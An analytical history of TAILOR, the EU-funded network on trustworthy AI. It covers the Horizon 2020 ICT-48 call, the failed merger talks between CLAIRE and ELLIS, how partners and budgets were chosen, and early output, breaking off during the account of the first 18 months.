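# The founding of TAILOR, the EU network of excellence on trustworthy AI, under the Horizon 2020 ICT-48 call

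## What the ICT-48 call asked for and why

TAILOR was a network of European research centres, coordinated by Linköping University in Sweden, that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. It was one of four networks that the European Commission chose to fund through the ICT-48-2020 competition, which opened in July 2019.

The money came from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of €77 billion according to EUbusiness. The Commission distributed most of it through competitive calls. A work programme covering several years listed topics and gave each one's problem, the kind of project the Commission would fund, the budget and the deadline. Organisations then formed a consortium, a group that signs one grant agreement under a single coordinating institution, and wrote a proposal for a topic. ICT-48 offered two types of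 grant. A Research and Innovation Action (RIA) pays for research, and each network would be funded this way. A Coordination and Support Action (CSA) pays for work around the research, such as events and exchanges of practice, and the Commission wanted one CSA to link the networks.

The "2020" in the topic's name is the budget year. The European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 5.i. Information and Communication Technologies* (2019) lists the topic in the 2020 column of its budget table, although applications were open from 9 July to 13 November 2019. Applicants were competing for money from the 2020 EU budget, which the EU had not yet adopted.

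Two associations of researchers, both founded in 2018, had a large stake in the outcome. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, covers all branches of AI and had 341 member groups and institutions by December 2019. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, concentrates on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. It began with an open letter in April 2018 (ELLIS, 2018).

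The term "trustworthy AI" was newer still. In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines that define it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

### The terms

The European Commission's call, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, provided for up to four networks and suggested a grant of up to €12 million for each, though a consortium could ask for more or less. The budget was €48 million for the networks, plus €2 million for the coordination grant.

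Each network had to work in at least one of four fields. TAILOR's field was the foundations of AI, which the Commission grouped with "trusted AI solutions", meaning systems that are explainable, verifiable, reliable and unbiased. The other three were intelligent robots; perception and interaction with humans; and AI hardware together with AI that runs on local devices. In all four fields, the Commission expected ethical and trustworthy AI to become the trademark of AI "made in Europe".

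The call set many requirements for a grant of this size. Each network needed leading scientists from major centres and a common research agenda, with a roadmap, targets and a method for monitoring progress. Its members had to build ties through joint projects, staff exchanges or similar activities, and test their results on practical use cases. Industrial research teams had to take part and help set the priorities, since companies would know which technical limits were holding up deployment. Every proposal also had to include doctoral and postdoctoral programmes run jointly by universities and companies. The Commission wanted these programmes to establish an internationally recognised European brand of industrial PhD and to keep graduates in Europe.

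The networks also had to use the AI-on-Demand platform, a shared website for AI tools, data and expertise, as their backbone and make their algorithms and tools available through it. The Commission had already put €20 million into AI4EU, the project building the platform, according to the launch announcement relayed in *AI Excellence in Europe* (2019) by BayFOR, a Bavarian funding agency.

The networks also had to spread the latest knowledge to all academic and industrial AI laboratories in Europe. This was in tension with the demand for leading scientists, since most of those laboratories would be outside any consortium. One way to reach them was to give up to 20% of a network's grant to third parties, which the European Commission allowed only in the form of grants. The ceiling was €2.4 million for a €12 million network and €9.6 million for all four networks together. Passing money on was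 optional, so a consortium could instead meet the duty with summer schools and a good website.

### The argument for pooling

Without the language about powerhouses, the Commission's case for the call comes down to four premises:

1. Europe has many strong AI research centres.
2. These centres work apart from one another, so their efforts are scattered and partly duplicated.
3. Competing internationally takes critical mass, meaning enough people working together on the same problems.
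4. Paying for networks of centres will create that mass.

The claim about strong centres goes back to *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the European Commission policy paper (a "Communication") that set out the EU's AI strategy in April 2018. It rests on a count of the hundred institutions with the most-cited AI research, of which 32 were in Europe, 30 in the United States and 15 in China. Europe's lead was small, and the count does not show how many of its 32 institutions were near the top. The Commission was more worried about money. It estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and warned of a brain drain. It devoted two sentences to research centres, promising to strengthen them and to encourage their "collaboration and networking".

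The promise became a plan in December 2018. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how officials from the member states, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission worked it out in meetings between June and November. Its detailed annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), already contains much of the later call, including the goal of critical mass through tighter networks, a budget of €50 million for 2020, and the passage on industrial PhDs in almost the same words. It also loosely defines an AI excellence centre as a research centre with strong expertise in AI.

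The annex, however, supports the call's diagnosis less directly than the call implies. One sentence in the annex praises Europe's many leading research centres and adds that "joining forces is essential in order to be competitive at the global level". The Commission reused this sentence in the call, but inserted "efforts are scattered", put "therefore" before the part about joining forces, and attributed the whole to the April Communication and the plan. In the plan's section on research, the concern about duplicated effort is about large test facilities, such as sites for testing self-driving vehicles. Where the annex uses the word "fragmented", it describes levels of investment.

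The plan to connect research centres presumably rested on a belief that they were working separately. In the call, the Commission cited no count of duplicated projects and no figures on how often European laboratories already worked together. The plan had asked member states to map their AI research centres during 2019, the same year as the call, and that survey might have tested the belief.

### Three senses of fragmentation

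Research is fragmented when it is divided among groups that do not work together. The groups may be separated by country, as when teams in Sweden and Italy answer to separate funders and never meet. They may be separated by discipline, as when a machine-learning group and a group working on logical reasoning share a corridor but have no joint projects. They may also be separated by organisation, with people in the same country and field split between different institutions, between university and industry, or between rival associations.

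A network can reduce some of these divisions without reducing others. A network of machine-learning laboratories from twelve countries, for example, would do a good deal to connect researchers across national borders but nothing to connect disciplines. Anyone assessing whether a network reduced fragmentation therefore has to specify which kind.

In the call, the European Commission focused mainly on the division of research by country. It wanted to bring the best scientists, "distributed all over Europe", into tighter European networks, and it justified the spending on the grounds of Europe's strategic autonomy. It paid less attention to divisions between disciplines. Each network needed the variety of disciplines its objectives required but could keep to a single field, which left the coordination grant to bridge the gaps between networks. The field of foundations was a partial exception,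 because there the Commission named learning and reasoning together, and researchers in these two traditions often work separately.

In the call text, the Commission wrote at length about bringing universities and companies together but did not mention rival associations of researchers. Yet its launch announcement, as BayFOR relayed it, described a long-term effort to "unify the European AI community". A competition for four places is an odd way to do that, since it gives associations as much reason to bid against each other as to merge.

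### Whether pooling could cure the problem

Researchers mostly agreed that European AI was fragmented. ELLIS's *Executive Summary*, which dates from after the call's results, describes "separate islands of excellence" that lack critical mass. CLAIRE wrote in December 2019 that it wanted to help overcome fragmentation. Their agreement gives the diagnosis some support, but neither association was disinterested, since both backed bids for the money.

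ELLIS was less confident about Europe's strength. In its open letter, it wrote that Europe was "not keeping up", that many of the top laboratories and the top places to do a PhD were in North America, and that China and North America were investing far more. Nature's *Europe’s AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018) reported that the scientists behind ELLIS thought universities on the continent were rapidly losing talent to industry in the United States and China. This is consistent with the citation count, since Europe could have many good centres but few of the very best. Pooling looks attractive in roughly that situation. But if the best people are leaving, a network has to give them a reason to stay, which is harder than introducing them to each other.

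CLAIRE objected to the scale of the funding. It put the combined AI research budget of its member groups at well over €300 million a year, and judged this to be less than a third of what Europe needed to stay at the forefront. It compared this with the roughly €1 billion a year that goes to the particle physics laboratory CERN. CLAIRE's figures are rough. It also counted more than 20,000 researchers and staff, which implies a budget of about €15,000 per person, less than a salary. The budget probably leaves out much of what universities pay, or the headcount includes many people who also do other work. Even so, the implied gap is at least €600 million a year, while ICT-48 provided a one-off total of €50 million.

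Pooling resources saves the money spent on duplicated work, but this alone could make up a threefold funding shortfall only if two-thirds of existing spending went on duplication, and nobody claimed that it did. The term "critical mass" suggests that people also achieve more by working together than apart, beyond these savings. That may well be true of some problems, but the Commission gave no figure for how large a critical mass is or how far Europe was from having one. CLAIRE called the funding "very limited" and valued the call largely as preparation for bigger sums later.

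ELLIS had a different kind of complaint. Its summary lists what stops European institutions from keeping their best people: uncompetitive salaries, heavy teaching loads, rigid institutions that make it hard to move between university and industry or to start a company, and fragmentation. Networks directly address only fragmentation. They can also help with rigidity, and the call provided for academics to take internships in industry and for mechanisms such as incubators to exploit new ideas. A grant can pay a postdoctoral researcher for a few years, but it does not change a university's pay scale, and a professor who visits a partner laboratory still has to teach at home.

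ELLIS thought much more was necessary. It wanted an intergovernmental organisation that ran its own institutes and offered attractive salaries, guaranteed lifetime positions, and reduced teaching for researchers who split their time with a university. In the meantime, it asked each local "unit" to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years, and the first set of units committed more than €200 million of their own funds. ELLIS saw EU funding as a way to help start the network and include scientists from countries that could not pay for themselves, but it did not expect the EU to provide most of the money.

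The authorities that could change salaries and teaching rules were mostly national and regional, and researchers lobbied them too. In April 2019 the Royal Society (2019) and Leopoldina, the British and German national academies of science, convened a workshop on European collaboration in AI. According to ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action*, machine-learning researchers from ten countries used a meeting of the two academies in Stuttgart to discuss recommendations with the head of the Baden-Württemberg government. That government later set aside substantial funds for an institute.

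The Commission never presented ICT-48 as the whole answer. It was raising its spending on AI under Horizon 2020 to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, and the coordinated plan has separate measures for private investment and for attracting skilled workers from abroad. The €50 million for networks is easy to defend as one measure among several.

The results the European Commission expected from the call are harder to reconcile with that modest role. They include making Europe "a research powerhouse for AI" and the nest for future generations of scientists, but the Commission gave no baseline or figures for them. In a topic on support for startups in the same work programme, it told applicants to supply metrics and measure success against a defined baseline. For ICT-48, it left each network to set its own targets in its proposal.

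## How the TAILOR proposal was formed and selected

CLAIRE and ELLIS began as allies. On the day in 2018 when the Commission's High-Level Expert Group first met, CLAIRE wrote that it saw much value in ELLIS's plans for machine learning and was pleased to be working with ELLIS's supporters. That October, according to I/O Magazine (2018), the two associations endorsed each other's proposals, which they saw as complementary, and coordinated their efforts. Cooperation was easy while neither could gain at the other's expense. ICT-48 changed that because the Commission had put learning and reasoning into a single field, the foundations of AI, and both associations had good reason to bid in it.

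On 18 June 2019, three weeks before the ICT-48 call opened, CLAIRE wrote in its *Updates* that it was already coordinating the community's efforts for the call. Its strategy included a network proposal on the foundations of AI, which became TAILOR, and a proposal for the coordination grant, which became VISION. CLAIRE invited ELLIS to cooperate on both.

### The coordinator and the idea

Fredrik Heintz, an associate professor at Linköping University, coordinated the TAILOR proposal. When the results came out, Linköping University (2020) described him as a member of the Commission's expert group and director of the graduate school of WASP, a large Swedish research programme on AI, autonomous systems and software. CLAIRE lists him as president of the Swedish AI Society and a member of CLAIRE's extended core team, which was part of the association's leadership.

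WASP was probably Linköping's best asset. Every ICT-48 network had to run joint doctoral programmes, and Heintz already directed WASP's graduate school, which had more than 250 PhD students. He called the Swedish investment in WASP an important factor in the university's leading role. Linköping also had supporters of both CLAIRE and ELLIS on its staff, which mattered when the two associations discussed who should lead a joint bid.

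The name TAILOR comes from "trustworthy AI" and the initials of learning, optimisation and reasoning. Reasoning systems draw conclusions from explicit facts and rules, and optimisation methods search a large set of possible solutions for the best one. According to the project summary in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, integrating the three approaches is "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness, because none of them is sufficient alone.

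This is partly reasonable, because combining machine learning with written rules might give some of the advantages of each. A system that has learned to read medical scans may be accurate without anyone being able to check how it reaches its answers, whereas people can inspect written rules but may struggle to write ones that cover every scan. The word "only" is harder to defend. One of ELLIS's research programmes, with Samuel Kaski of Aalto University among its directors, aimed to measure and verify the robustness of machine-learning systems from within machine learning. A researcher could therefore share TAILOR's goal and still think its approach was unnecessarily indirect.

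### The talks with ELLIS

Kaski was also one of ELLIS's two negotiators in the summer of 2019. Most of what is publicly known about those talks comes from an appendix to an update that CLAIRE published on 18 December 2019, after members had asked about its dealings with ELLIS. Members of CLAIRE's extended core team reviewed the notes and emails behind the account, and CLAIRE sent a slightly condensed version to the ELLIS board. ELLIS does not seem to have published its own account, so what follows is CLAIRE's.

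ELLIS at first responded positively to CLAIRE's invitation. But in early July its board told CLAIRE that it preferred to concentrate on its own network proposal while exploring whether the two proposals could be combined. It had found nobody to help write the coordination proposal.

CLAIRE tried again in mid-August, offering to cooperate on both proposals and on two other topics. This time ELLIS was interested in merging the two network proposals. Kaski and Arnold Smeulders, who led the ELLIS bid, negotiated with Heintz and Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University and a founder of CLAIRE. Both ELLIS representatives declined to talk informally before the first formal meeting. CLAIRE thought this would have helped the two sides find common ground quickly.

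ELLIS proposed a joint network in which the two associations would have equal representation. CLAIRE was willing to accept on two conditions:

1. The network would keep a highly visible focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI.
2. CLAIRE and ELLIS would coordinate it jointly, or else Heintz would coordinate it, since CLAIRE considered its own proposal broader and further developed.

The second condition conflicted with an EU rule that each project must have a single coordinating institution, so joint coordination was not possible, at least formally. CLAIRE's other option was for Linköping to coordinate. CLAIRE could point to ELLIS supporters there, but the candidate for coordinator was part of CLAIRE's leadership. ELLIS had offered an equal partnership and may well have felt that this fell short of one. According to CLAIRE, ELLIS would not consider Linköping as coordinator and also did not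 want to focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI. CLAIRE saw room for further discussion on both points, but ELLIS abandoned the merger.

ELLIS instead suggested what the negotiators called "room in your house". CLAIRE would keep TAILOR, and ELLIS would have full control of one work package, a block of the project with its own tasks and a sizeable budget. Some people in CLAIRE worried about how this would look to outsiders and whether it would produce any meaningful scientific cooperation. CLAIRE still accepted the offer in full on 14 September, but ELLIS withdrew it on 19 September without further discussion, eight weeks before the deadline. The two teams then submitted separate, uncoordinated proposals on the foundations of AI.

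CLAIRE reports that ELLIS explained "much later" that the arrangement had depended on finding roles in more than one consortium, which ELLIS had failed to do. This explanation is believable, because joining several consortia would have spread the risk in a competition for four places, and a single work package would have left ELLIS dependent on one bid. It is less clear why ELLIS made the offer before it knew whether the other roles were available, or why it took so long to explain.

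CLAIRE's account is most trustworthy on the dates and the offers, since the ELLIS board could have disputed them. It is weaker on motives. In the main text of the update, CLAIRE wrote that it did not fully understand why the talks had failed, and that its commitment to human-centred AI had "appeared" to be an obstacle for ELLIS. It also noted, with some satisfaction, that ELLIS had recently adopted the same focus.

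### Why a merger was hard

ELLIS set out its view of the field in May 2020, after the competition had ended. The executive summary helps explain the dispute, although it doesn't establish what happened in the talks. ELLIS described machine learning as the driving force of modern AI and credited it with virtually all of the dramatic recent progress. It also complained that the Commission's expert group was "biased towards classical rule-based AI", meaning systems that follow rules written by people.

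By CLAIRE's count, ten of its supporters sat on that expert group, and they were deeply involved in preparing the ethics guidelines. ELLIS thought the group was biased against its kind of research, and CLAIRE wanted the group's term, "trustworthy AI", to be highly visible in the joint network. ELLIS had no obvious objection to trustworthiness itself, since by May 2020 it had a programme on human-centric machine learning that covered fairness, transparency and accountability. It may have objected to the label, to what the label implied about reasoning and rules, or to having a rival choose the theme, but CLAIRE's account does not show which.

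The funding rules gave both sides another reason to stay separate. A merged network could expect one grant of about €12 million, while two separate networks could win two. A merger would increase expected funding only if the joint bid's chance of winning was greater than the sum of the two separate bids' chances. Both bids won, and the two networks together received roughly twice what a single network would have. As a result, the Commission funded two networks that covered overlapping areas, each backed by a different association.

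### Choosing the partners

According to Linköping University, over 130 universities and other organisations applied to join TAILOR. The winning consortium had 55 partners from 20 countries. Most were research centres, and the rest included some large companies.

Heintz said the organisers considered the quality of the research, tried to cover the full range of AI expertise the project needed, and wanted all of Europe to be represented. He did not say how they weighed these criteria, which can conflict. For instance, a second excellent machine-learning group from Germany might do better on quality than an automated planning group from a country with no other partner, but worse on breadth and representation. TAILOR needed a breadth of expertise because integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning requires specialists in each. Representation across Europe made sense for a call concerned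 mainly with division by country.

Many of the groups without a place in the consortium became network members and could join TAILOR's activities without signing the grant agreement. CLAIRE says it designed both TAILOR and VISION to include researchers outside the funded consortia, among them everyone in CLAIRE and ELLIS. This also benefited CLAIRE, which depended on the goodwill of several hundred member groups, most of which would get nothing from the grant.

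CLAIRE set up the TAILOR project, according to *H2020 project TAILOR to build a European network of excellence in AI*, a notice from CRIL, a French partner laboratory. CLAIRE later counted 88 members of its network within the 55 partners. The count can exceed the number of partners because several groups at one university can each belong to CLAIRE.

However, the core partners that TAILOR (2020) listed at its first workshop include Leuven, Darmstadt, Freiburg, Oxford and EPFL in Lausanne, all of which had ELLIS units by May 2020. Sharing a university is still a weak connection. Luc De Raedt of Leuven, for example, helped to organise the TAILOR workshop but is not among the three researchers whom ELLIS listed for its Leuven unit.

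### The competition

Two days after the deadline of 13 November 2019, the European Commission reported that it had received 14 network proposals for up to four places and two coordination proposals for one place. The number of network proposals was small by the standards of the programme. ICT-38, a topic in the following batch of calls with a similar research budget of €47 million, attracted 73 research proposals. But ICT-48 bids were very large, and each could include many institutions. If all 14 consortia asked for the suggested €12 million, they requested €168 million in total, three and a half times the money available.

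CLAIRE's members and supporters were deeply involved in at least six of the 14 network proposals, had some part in several others, and worked on both coordination proposals. For VISION, CLAIRE approached every network consortium it knew of and obtained letters of support from nine of the 14. One letter came from ELISE, the ELLIS-led network, so the two sides still cooperated to some extent after the merger collapsed.

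The results became public in mid-March 2020, four months after the deadline. CLAIRE's press release and CRIL's notice are both dated 13 March, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) distributed CLAIRE's release on 16 March. ELLIS (2020) announced ELISE's success on 18 March, and Linköping University published its own news the next day. The winners had been selected but still had to prepare their grant agreements with the Commission before they could start work.

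The winners and their leaders, as described in DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"* (2020) and Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe’s AI excellence*, were:

| Project | Leader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Fredrik Heintz, Linköping University, Sweden | Foundations of trustworthy AI, combining learning, optimisation and reasoning |
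| ELISE | Samuel Kaski, Aalto University, Finland | Fundamental AI research with machine learning as its starting point |
| HumanE-AI-Net | Paul Lukowicz, DFKI, Germany | AI that enhances human intelligence and does not replace it |
| AI4Media | Yiannis Kompatsiaris, Centre for Research and Technology Hellas, Greece | AI for the media sector, with attention to society and democracy |
| VISION | Holger Hoos, Leiden University, Netherlands | Coordination among the four networks and with the Commission |

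### Two claims of victory

In the press release DFKI distributed, CLAIRE pointed out that its members coordinated four of the five winning projects and called this a "resounding success" that confirmed its leading role in European AI. Aalto University wrote that ELISE, one of the five winners, had received top scores among all proposals in the round.

CLAIRE's count is accurate, but only TAILOR and VISION were its own proposals. HumanE-AI-Net grew out of a consortium that CLAIRE had listed in December 2019, alongside ELLIS, among the "other key players" with which it wanted closer ties. The claim is still true because Lukowicz's employer, DFKI, was a founding member of CLAIRE. But ELLIS members also took part in HumanE-AI-Net, and several CLAIRE members were in ELISE. If one counts only the proposals an association developed itself, CLAIRE won two projects and ELLIS one.

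The tally for the networks is not very surprising either, given how many bids CLAIRE's people had joined. Suppose that they were deeply involved in exactly six of the 14 and that TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media were among those six. Choosing four winners at random would then have given CLAIRE's six bids at least three of the places about one time in six. With more than six bids, the chance would have been higher. The Commission did not choose at random, and the result is some evidence that CLAIRE backed good proposals, but only weak evidence that evaluators preferred CLAIRE's vision of AI.

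ELISE's claim to "top scores" is harder to check, and the phrase could mean either the highest score or one of the highest. On 7 April 2020, the Commission posted an overview of the evaluation results for H2020-ICT-2019-3, the batch of four topics that included ICT-48. ELLIS repeated the claim in its May summary but cited Aalto's announcement, not the Commission's overview, so the claim depends on the account of the winners, who would at least have known their own score.

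The scores don't establish that machine learning is at the core of modern AI research, although Aalto went further and took them as evidence of this. Evaluators of EU proposals also judge expected impact and the quality of management, and a well-planned project can score highly in any branch of the field. The same evaluation also selected TAILOR, whose premise was that learning is not sufficient by itself.

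VISION gave CLAIRE a coordinating role rather than a research grant. In Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020), Hoos welcomed an "official mandate from the European Commission" to bring Europe's AI communities together. The word "mandate" is somewhat too strong for a coordination grant of about €2 million. The call asked the winner to build links among the four networks and with the wider community, but gave it no authority over any of them. Hoos also chaired CLAIRE's executive board, and his institute at Leiden was to be a member of two of the three networks that CLAIRE counted as its own. He was therefore not a neutral party, yet he had to coordinate ELISE, the network of the association with which he had failed to reach an agreement six months earlier.

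## What the grant paid for, who took part and how long it ran

The TAILOR partners began work on 1 September 2020 under grant agreement 952215, a Research and Innovation Action coordinated by Linköping University. The University of Bologna, one of the partners, lists the total EU contribution as €12,000,000. That is the maximum the Commission had suggested, so the organisers probably set the budget first and planned the work to fit it.

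### A three-year plan that took four years

The partners' websites give two different end dates. According to the University of Bologna and Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, the project was to end on 31 August 2023, after 36 months. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel and CNR-ILC, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, give 31 August 2024. Both also describe the project as over, so their information is probably more recent.

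The project's own deadlines support the later date. TAILOR scheduled the last deliverables for its training and collaboration work for month 36, which fits a three-year plan. But it scheduled the second version of its handbook on trustworthy AI, an online encyclopedia of the field's terms, for month 46, or June 2024. AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund* gives 30 April 2024 as the last date for researchers to apply to the project for travel and workshop money. The four years were therefore an extension of a three-year plan.

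None of these partners explains the extra year. The pandemic, which disrupted travel early in the project, is a possible but unconfirmed reason. The partners that list the later date don't mention a sum either, so it is unclear whether the extension brought more money. If it did not, average spending fell from €4 million a year to €3 million.

### Who counted as a partner

CLAIRE puts the number of partners at 55, as does CRIL's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*; this was the figure at the time of selection. Linköping University's *TAILOR* and CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, the project's report on its first 18 months, both give 54. Neither CLAIRE nor Linköping explains the change. One organisation may have dropped out before the grant began, or the partners may have been counted differently.

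The CORDIS database gives a third figure, which is easy to reconcile. It lists 58 participants, not counting the coordinator, Linköping. Five of the 58 are "linked third parties", organisations affiliated with a partner that do some of its work without signing the grant agreement. Subtracting these five and adding Linköping gives 54. Three of the linked third parties are in France and two are in Slovakia. Two of the five stopped participating before the end.

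The project divided its 54 partners into 23 core partners, 21 other partners and 10 industrial partners. The University of Bologna lists all 54, and only eight are obviously companies: ABB, Bosch, EDF, Engineering, Philips, Tieto, Volkswagen and ZF. The industrial group therefore probably included some public bodies that would use AI, such as the Dutch statistics office.

On the Bologna list, Germany and Italy had eight partners each and France and the Netherlands six each, so four of the 20 countries supplied just over half the consortium. Eleven countries had a single partner. The Czech Republic, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia had five partners combined, and Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and the Baltic states had none. The 20 countries counted as European included Israel. Heintz had wanted all of Europe represented, but the consortium alone did not achieve this.

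Network members, which were not automatically entitled to a share of the budget, could fill some of the gaps. Linköping University counts more than 100 of them. In the 18-month report, CORDIS adds around 100 to the 54 partners to reach "150 leading European research labs". About two-thirds of those labs had made a much smaller commitment than the partners.

### The case for combining three fields

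TAILOR's premise was that trustworthy AI takes learning, optimisation and reasoning together. A hospital that schedules operations could use all three:

- A learned system, trained on past operations, predicts how long the next one will take.
- An optimisation program takes these predictions and looks for the timetable that treats the most patients.
- A reasoning program applies the hospital's rules. If a patient is allergic to latex and one theatre uses latex gloves, it concludes that the patient must go elsewhere.

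In its 18-month report on CORDIS, the project argued that a new generation of AI systems should draw on the whole range of AI techniques, including logic, optimisation and planning. AI systems increasingly advise people on important decisions, so a radiologist or a passenger in a self-driving car needs grounds for trusting them. The project attributed part of the present distrust to the heavy use of "black-box methods relying only on data", whose workings people cannot inspect.

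However, the specialists in these techniques mostly worked apart. *TAILOR*, from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, describes machine reasoning, machine learning and optimisation as "mostly-disjoint communities", each working on different aspects of trustworthy AI. The Commission had worried mainly about fragmentation by country rather than by discipline. Some researchers already worked across the disciplines. In statistical relational AI, for instance, they combined logic with learning from data and applied the result to language processing and bioinformatics, although their methods did not scale well.

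The argument is weakest where it moves from "no approach is sufficient alone" to "trustworthy AI needs all three". Even if each approach is insufficient alone, two together might be enough, or learning might instead need better testing or closer human supervision. The project also blamed black-box methods for only "some" of the current problems with trust. The expert group's guidelines have seven requirements, including accountability, data governance and human oversight, and a better combination of algorithms seems unlikely to settle who is liable when a system causes harm.

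Combining methods does not remove the faults of each, either. Suppose the hospital's learned system regularly underestimates how long operations on older patients take. Even with correct rules and the best timetable for those predictions, the theatres overrun and the hospital keeps cancelling older patients' operations at the end of the day. A defender of TAILOR could fairly reply that the separate parts make this fault easier to trace, since staff can compare predicted and actual times without taking the whole system apart. That is a good reason to study integration, but it doesn't show that integration is the only way.

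Heintz later put the claim more cautiously, writing in the April 2024 slides *Towards Trustworthy AI* that trustworthy AI "will most likely require" integrating data-driven learning with knowledge-driven reasoning (Heintz, 2024). That sentence omits optimisation, although the project description elsewhere in the slides still includes learning, reasoning and optimisation. The more cautious claim is easier to defend and still justifies the network, because connecting separate communities is worth some money even if integration is only a promising approach.

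### What TAILOR planned to do

According to CORDIS, TAILOR would pursue this idea through a roadmap, a basic research programme, a connectivity fund and collaboration activities. These correspond fairly closely to what the Commission had asked for.

The roadmap was meant to meet the demand for a common research agenda. According to FBK, an Italian research institute and TAILOR partner, it was to cover the years 2020 to 2030, and the network would continuously track progress on it. According to the project description on CORDIS, the roadmap was to coordinate and guide the research. But the research did much to shape the roadmap, which TAILOR compiled about a year and a half into the project from material supplied by its scientific and innovation work packages. By then, the researchers were halfway through the three years originally planned. The roadmap could hardly have guided the work that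 produced it, though outsiders can still learn from it what experts think is worth doing.

TAILOR and its allies held workshops where companies and public bodies discussed their needs with researchers. The results went into the roadmap, in line with the Commission's request that industry help set priorities. Heintz also had government readers in mind. *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (Törneholm, 2022), a report on the finished document, includes his argument that legislation and standards must rest on knowledge and that researchers could provide it.

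The research programmes were where leading scientists from different centres would work on the same problems. There were five:

- Trustworthy AI, on properties such as explainability, safety, fairness and privacy.
- Paradigms and representations, on common ways to express learned and logical knowledge so that one system can use both.
- Acting, on systems that plan what to do and learn from the results.
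- Social contexts, on systems that have to deal with people and with other AI systems.
- AutoAI, on automating the design of AI systems so that building a sound one takes less expertise.

Most of these topics involve both learning and reasoning. For example, a researcher studying acting might combine a planner, which uses explicit rules to work out a sequence of steps, with a learned estimate of how likely each step is to fail. The programmes therefore gave specialists in different fields a practical reason to work together.

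TAILOR used the connectivity fund to meet its duty to reach laboratories outside the consortium. According to TAILOR's *Connectivity Fund*, it paid for workshops and for research visits of 1 to 12 months. A visitor needed an invitation from the host and had to be going from a non-TAILOR laboratory to a TAILOR one, or the reverse, so partners could not use the fund to visit each other. Either kind of laboratory could host a workshop, but only participants from outside TAILOR could receive money for attending. The organisers especially wanted to help young researchers gain experience at excellent laboratories. They also favoured visits that brought in missing expertise or built links with other European AI initiatives.

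The collaboration activities covered staff exchanges and training. TAILOR planned a training platform with online courses, summer schools in Bologna, Barcelona and Lancaster, and software to help researchers find collaborators. The Intelligent Systems Laboratory at the University of Bristol made one such tool by adapting a program that matches conference papers with reviewers. A user describes a topic, and the tool compares the description with the publications of people in TAILOR, suggests matches and explains each one.

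The doctoral plans were less ambitious than the industrial PhD programmes in the call. In its collaboration plan, TAILOR promised a survey of the partners' existing PhD programmes by month 9 and a proposal for a joint curriculum by month 18. A joint curriculum does not by itself place students in companies, but it may be all that a network can realistically arrange, since universities award the degrees.

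Two further requirements applied to all four instruments. FBK notes that the network was to use the AI-on-Demand platform as its backbone, and DFKI was to lead a work package on collaboration involving the network's research centres and industry.

TAILOR's objectives were vague. CNR-ILC lists six, including a strong pan-European network, critical mass, "sustained collaborations" and greater awareness of the subject across Europe. None has a numerical target, so an outsider could not tell from the objectives alone whether the partners had met them.

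### What €12 million could buy

An equal split of €12 million among 54 partners would give each about €222,000, or €74,000 a year over the planned three years. If the fourth year brought no extra money, the annual figure falls to about €56,000.

The connectivity fund took €1.5 million, or 12.5% of the budget, which left partners less to spend on their own work. TAILOR could have passed on up to €2.4 million under the call's 20% limit. After subtracting the fund, the average partner's share was about €194,000, or €65,000 a year over three years. That might pay for one junior researcher in many countries, but probably not in Switzerland.

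The €74,000 was also small compared with the laboratories' existing budgets. The research budgets that CLAIRE reported for its member groups in 2019 average almost €900,000 a year, so the grant added about 8%. Laboratories of that size could use it to hire someone to work with other centres, but had little financial reason to change their own research plans for it.

ELISE, the rival network, concentrated its money more than TAILOR did. ELLIS's *ELISE* lists 23 "organizing nodes" with duties in the project. Split equally, €12 million would give each node about €522,000, more than twice TAILOR's average. Other institutions joined as associate partners and could claim travel costs. Four organisations were in both consortia: Oxford, Fraunhofer, the Czech Technical University and CINI, an Italian association of university computing departments.

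These averages don't show how the money was actually split, so the difference between the networks may be smaller than it appears. If, for illustration, TAILOR's 23 core partners had shared three-quarters of the €10.5 million left after the connectivity fund, each would have received about €342,000. Each of the other 31 would have received about €85,000, or €28,000 a year over three years. TAILOR would then have looked much like ELISE, with a well-funded core and other institutions that had little more than enough money to take part.

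The connectivity fund was small for the number of people it was supposed to reach. It could pay for 25 awards at the maximum of €60,000, or 100 at an average of €15,000, which is about one for every network member. But the competition was open to all AI researchers in Europe, including those at laboratories with no connection to TAILOR, so even with modest awards most eligible researchers would get nothing.

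## Whether the funded network brought scattered research together

The call's last premise was that funding networks of centres would create critical mass. Evidence that TAILOR did this could be joint papers, researchers moving between laboratories, institutions that several laboratories ran together, or cooperation that continued after the funding ended. Each counts only to the extent that it would not have happened without the grant. If two partners had already written a paper together every year since 2015, for example, TAILOR could list each new one as a joint result even though the grant had not affected their collaboration.

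Ten consortia bid for a network grant in 2019 and lost, so TAILOR can be compared with them. If TAILOR's laboratories increased their joint work after 2020 by more than laboratories in the losing consortia did, the grant probably made a difference. The comparison would be imperfect, since the winning bids may have brought together people who already worked well with each other, and some institutions joined several bids. But it would be much better evidence than the bare count of papers in TAILOR's report on its first 18 months.

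### The first 18 months

TAILOR started in September 2020, during the pandemic. According to the project's report on CORDIS, the pandemic prevented travel, and the partners held no physical project meetings before March 2022. They worked together online instead, and organised or co-organised at least five conferences. Some in-person meetings were possible in this period. HumanE-AI-Net ran a four-day course in 2021 that 60 students attended in Berlin and 50 online, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

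By month 18, TAILOR had produced more than 100 articles. It classed more than 50 as "A-level", which presumably means they appeared in top-ranked journals or conferences. More than 14 had authors from at least two partners.

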